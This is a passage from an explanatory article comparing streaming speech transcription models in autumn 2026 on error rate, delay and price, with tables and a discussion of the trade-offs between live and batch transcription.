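New models arrived quickly over the following months. In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) reported first place among 32 streaming models. Two weeks later, on 1 October, Microsoft took over with MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which it introduced under the title *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026). By then the ranking had 38 models. The table combines the October results in 李's *微软上新三款语音AI模型* and Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026) with the August score of Google's live model:

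| Model | Developer | WER, final text | Delay | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Microsoft | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $9.00 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.7% | 0.49 s | not given |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | Meta | 3.1% | 0.16 s | about $3 |
| Ink Preview | Cartesia | 3.1% | 0.11 s | not given |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | ElevenLabs | 3.6% | 0.14 s | about $6.50 |
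| Ink-2 | Cartesia | 4.0% | 0.07 s | about $4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | Google | 4.0% | 0.40 s | about $9 |

Microsoft's model made about 30% fewer errors than Scribe v2 Realtime with almost the same delay. Its first text arrived after 0.12 seconds and had the same 2.5% error rate as its final text. Grok's model had an error rate of 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, but it took almost four times as long.

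Muse Voice Transcribe may be better value. Transcribing 100,000 minutes of live audio a month would cost about $300, against $900 for Microsoft's model, but it would get about 465,000 words wrong instead of 375,000. It has a lower error rate than Scribe v2 Realtime and costs less than half as much. It takes 0.02 seconds longer, which would be too little to notice.

Microsoft's live model also lacks the batch version's speaker labels, word-level timestamps and support for a list of expected terms, according to Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*. An agent talking with one caller has little need for speaker labels or timestamps. But a term list could matter a great deal to a pharmacy whose callers ask for drugs by name, and such a buyer might do better with a less accurate model that accepts one. The live model's price of $0.54 an hour, or $9 per 1,000 minutes, is also listed as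 a limited-time offer.

### What live transcription costs in accuracy and money

Companies that sell both kinds of transcription charge more for the live version, and it makes more errors:

| Model family | Batch WER | Live WER | Batch price | Live price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 2.5% | $1.67 | $9.00 |
| Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 3.6% | $3.67 | $6.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 4.0% | $5.00 | $9.00 |

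A live model has to finalize words before it receives the audio that follows, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. The test may also explain some of it, because Artificial Analysis cuts the earnings calls into pieces of about 30 seconds for most live models but gives most batch models the whole call.

A company that runs a voice agent can use both a live model and a batch model. The live model supplies the text the agent needs during the call, and the batch model transcribes the recording afterward for the company's files. With MAI-Transcribe-2, the second transcript would add $1.67 to the $9.00 the company already pays per 1,000 minutes. It would have about a fifth fewer errors than the live transcript if the calls resemble the test recordings.
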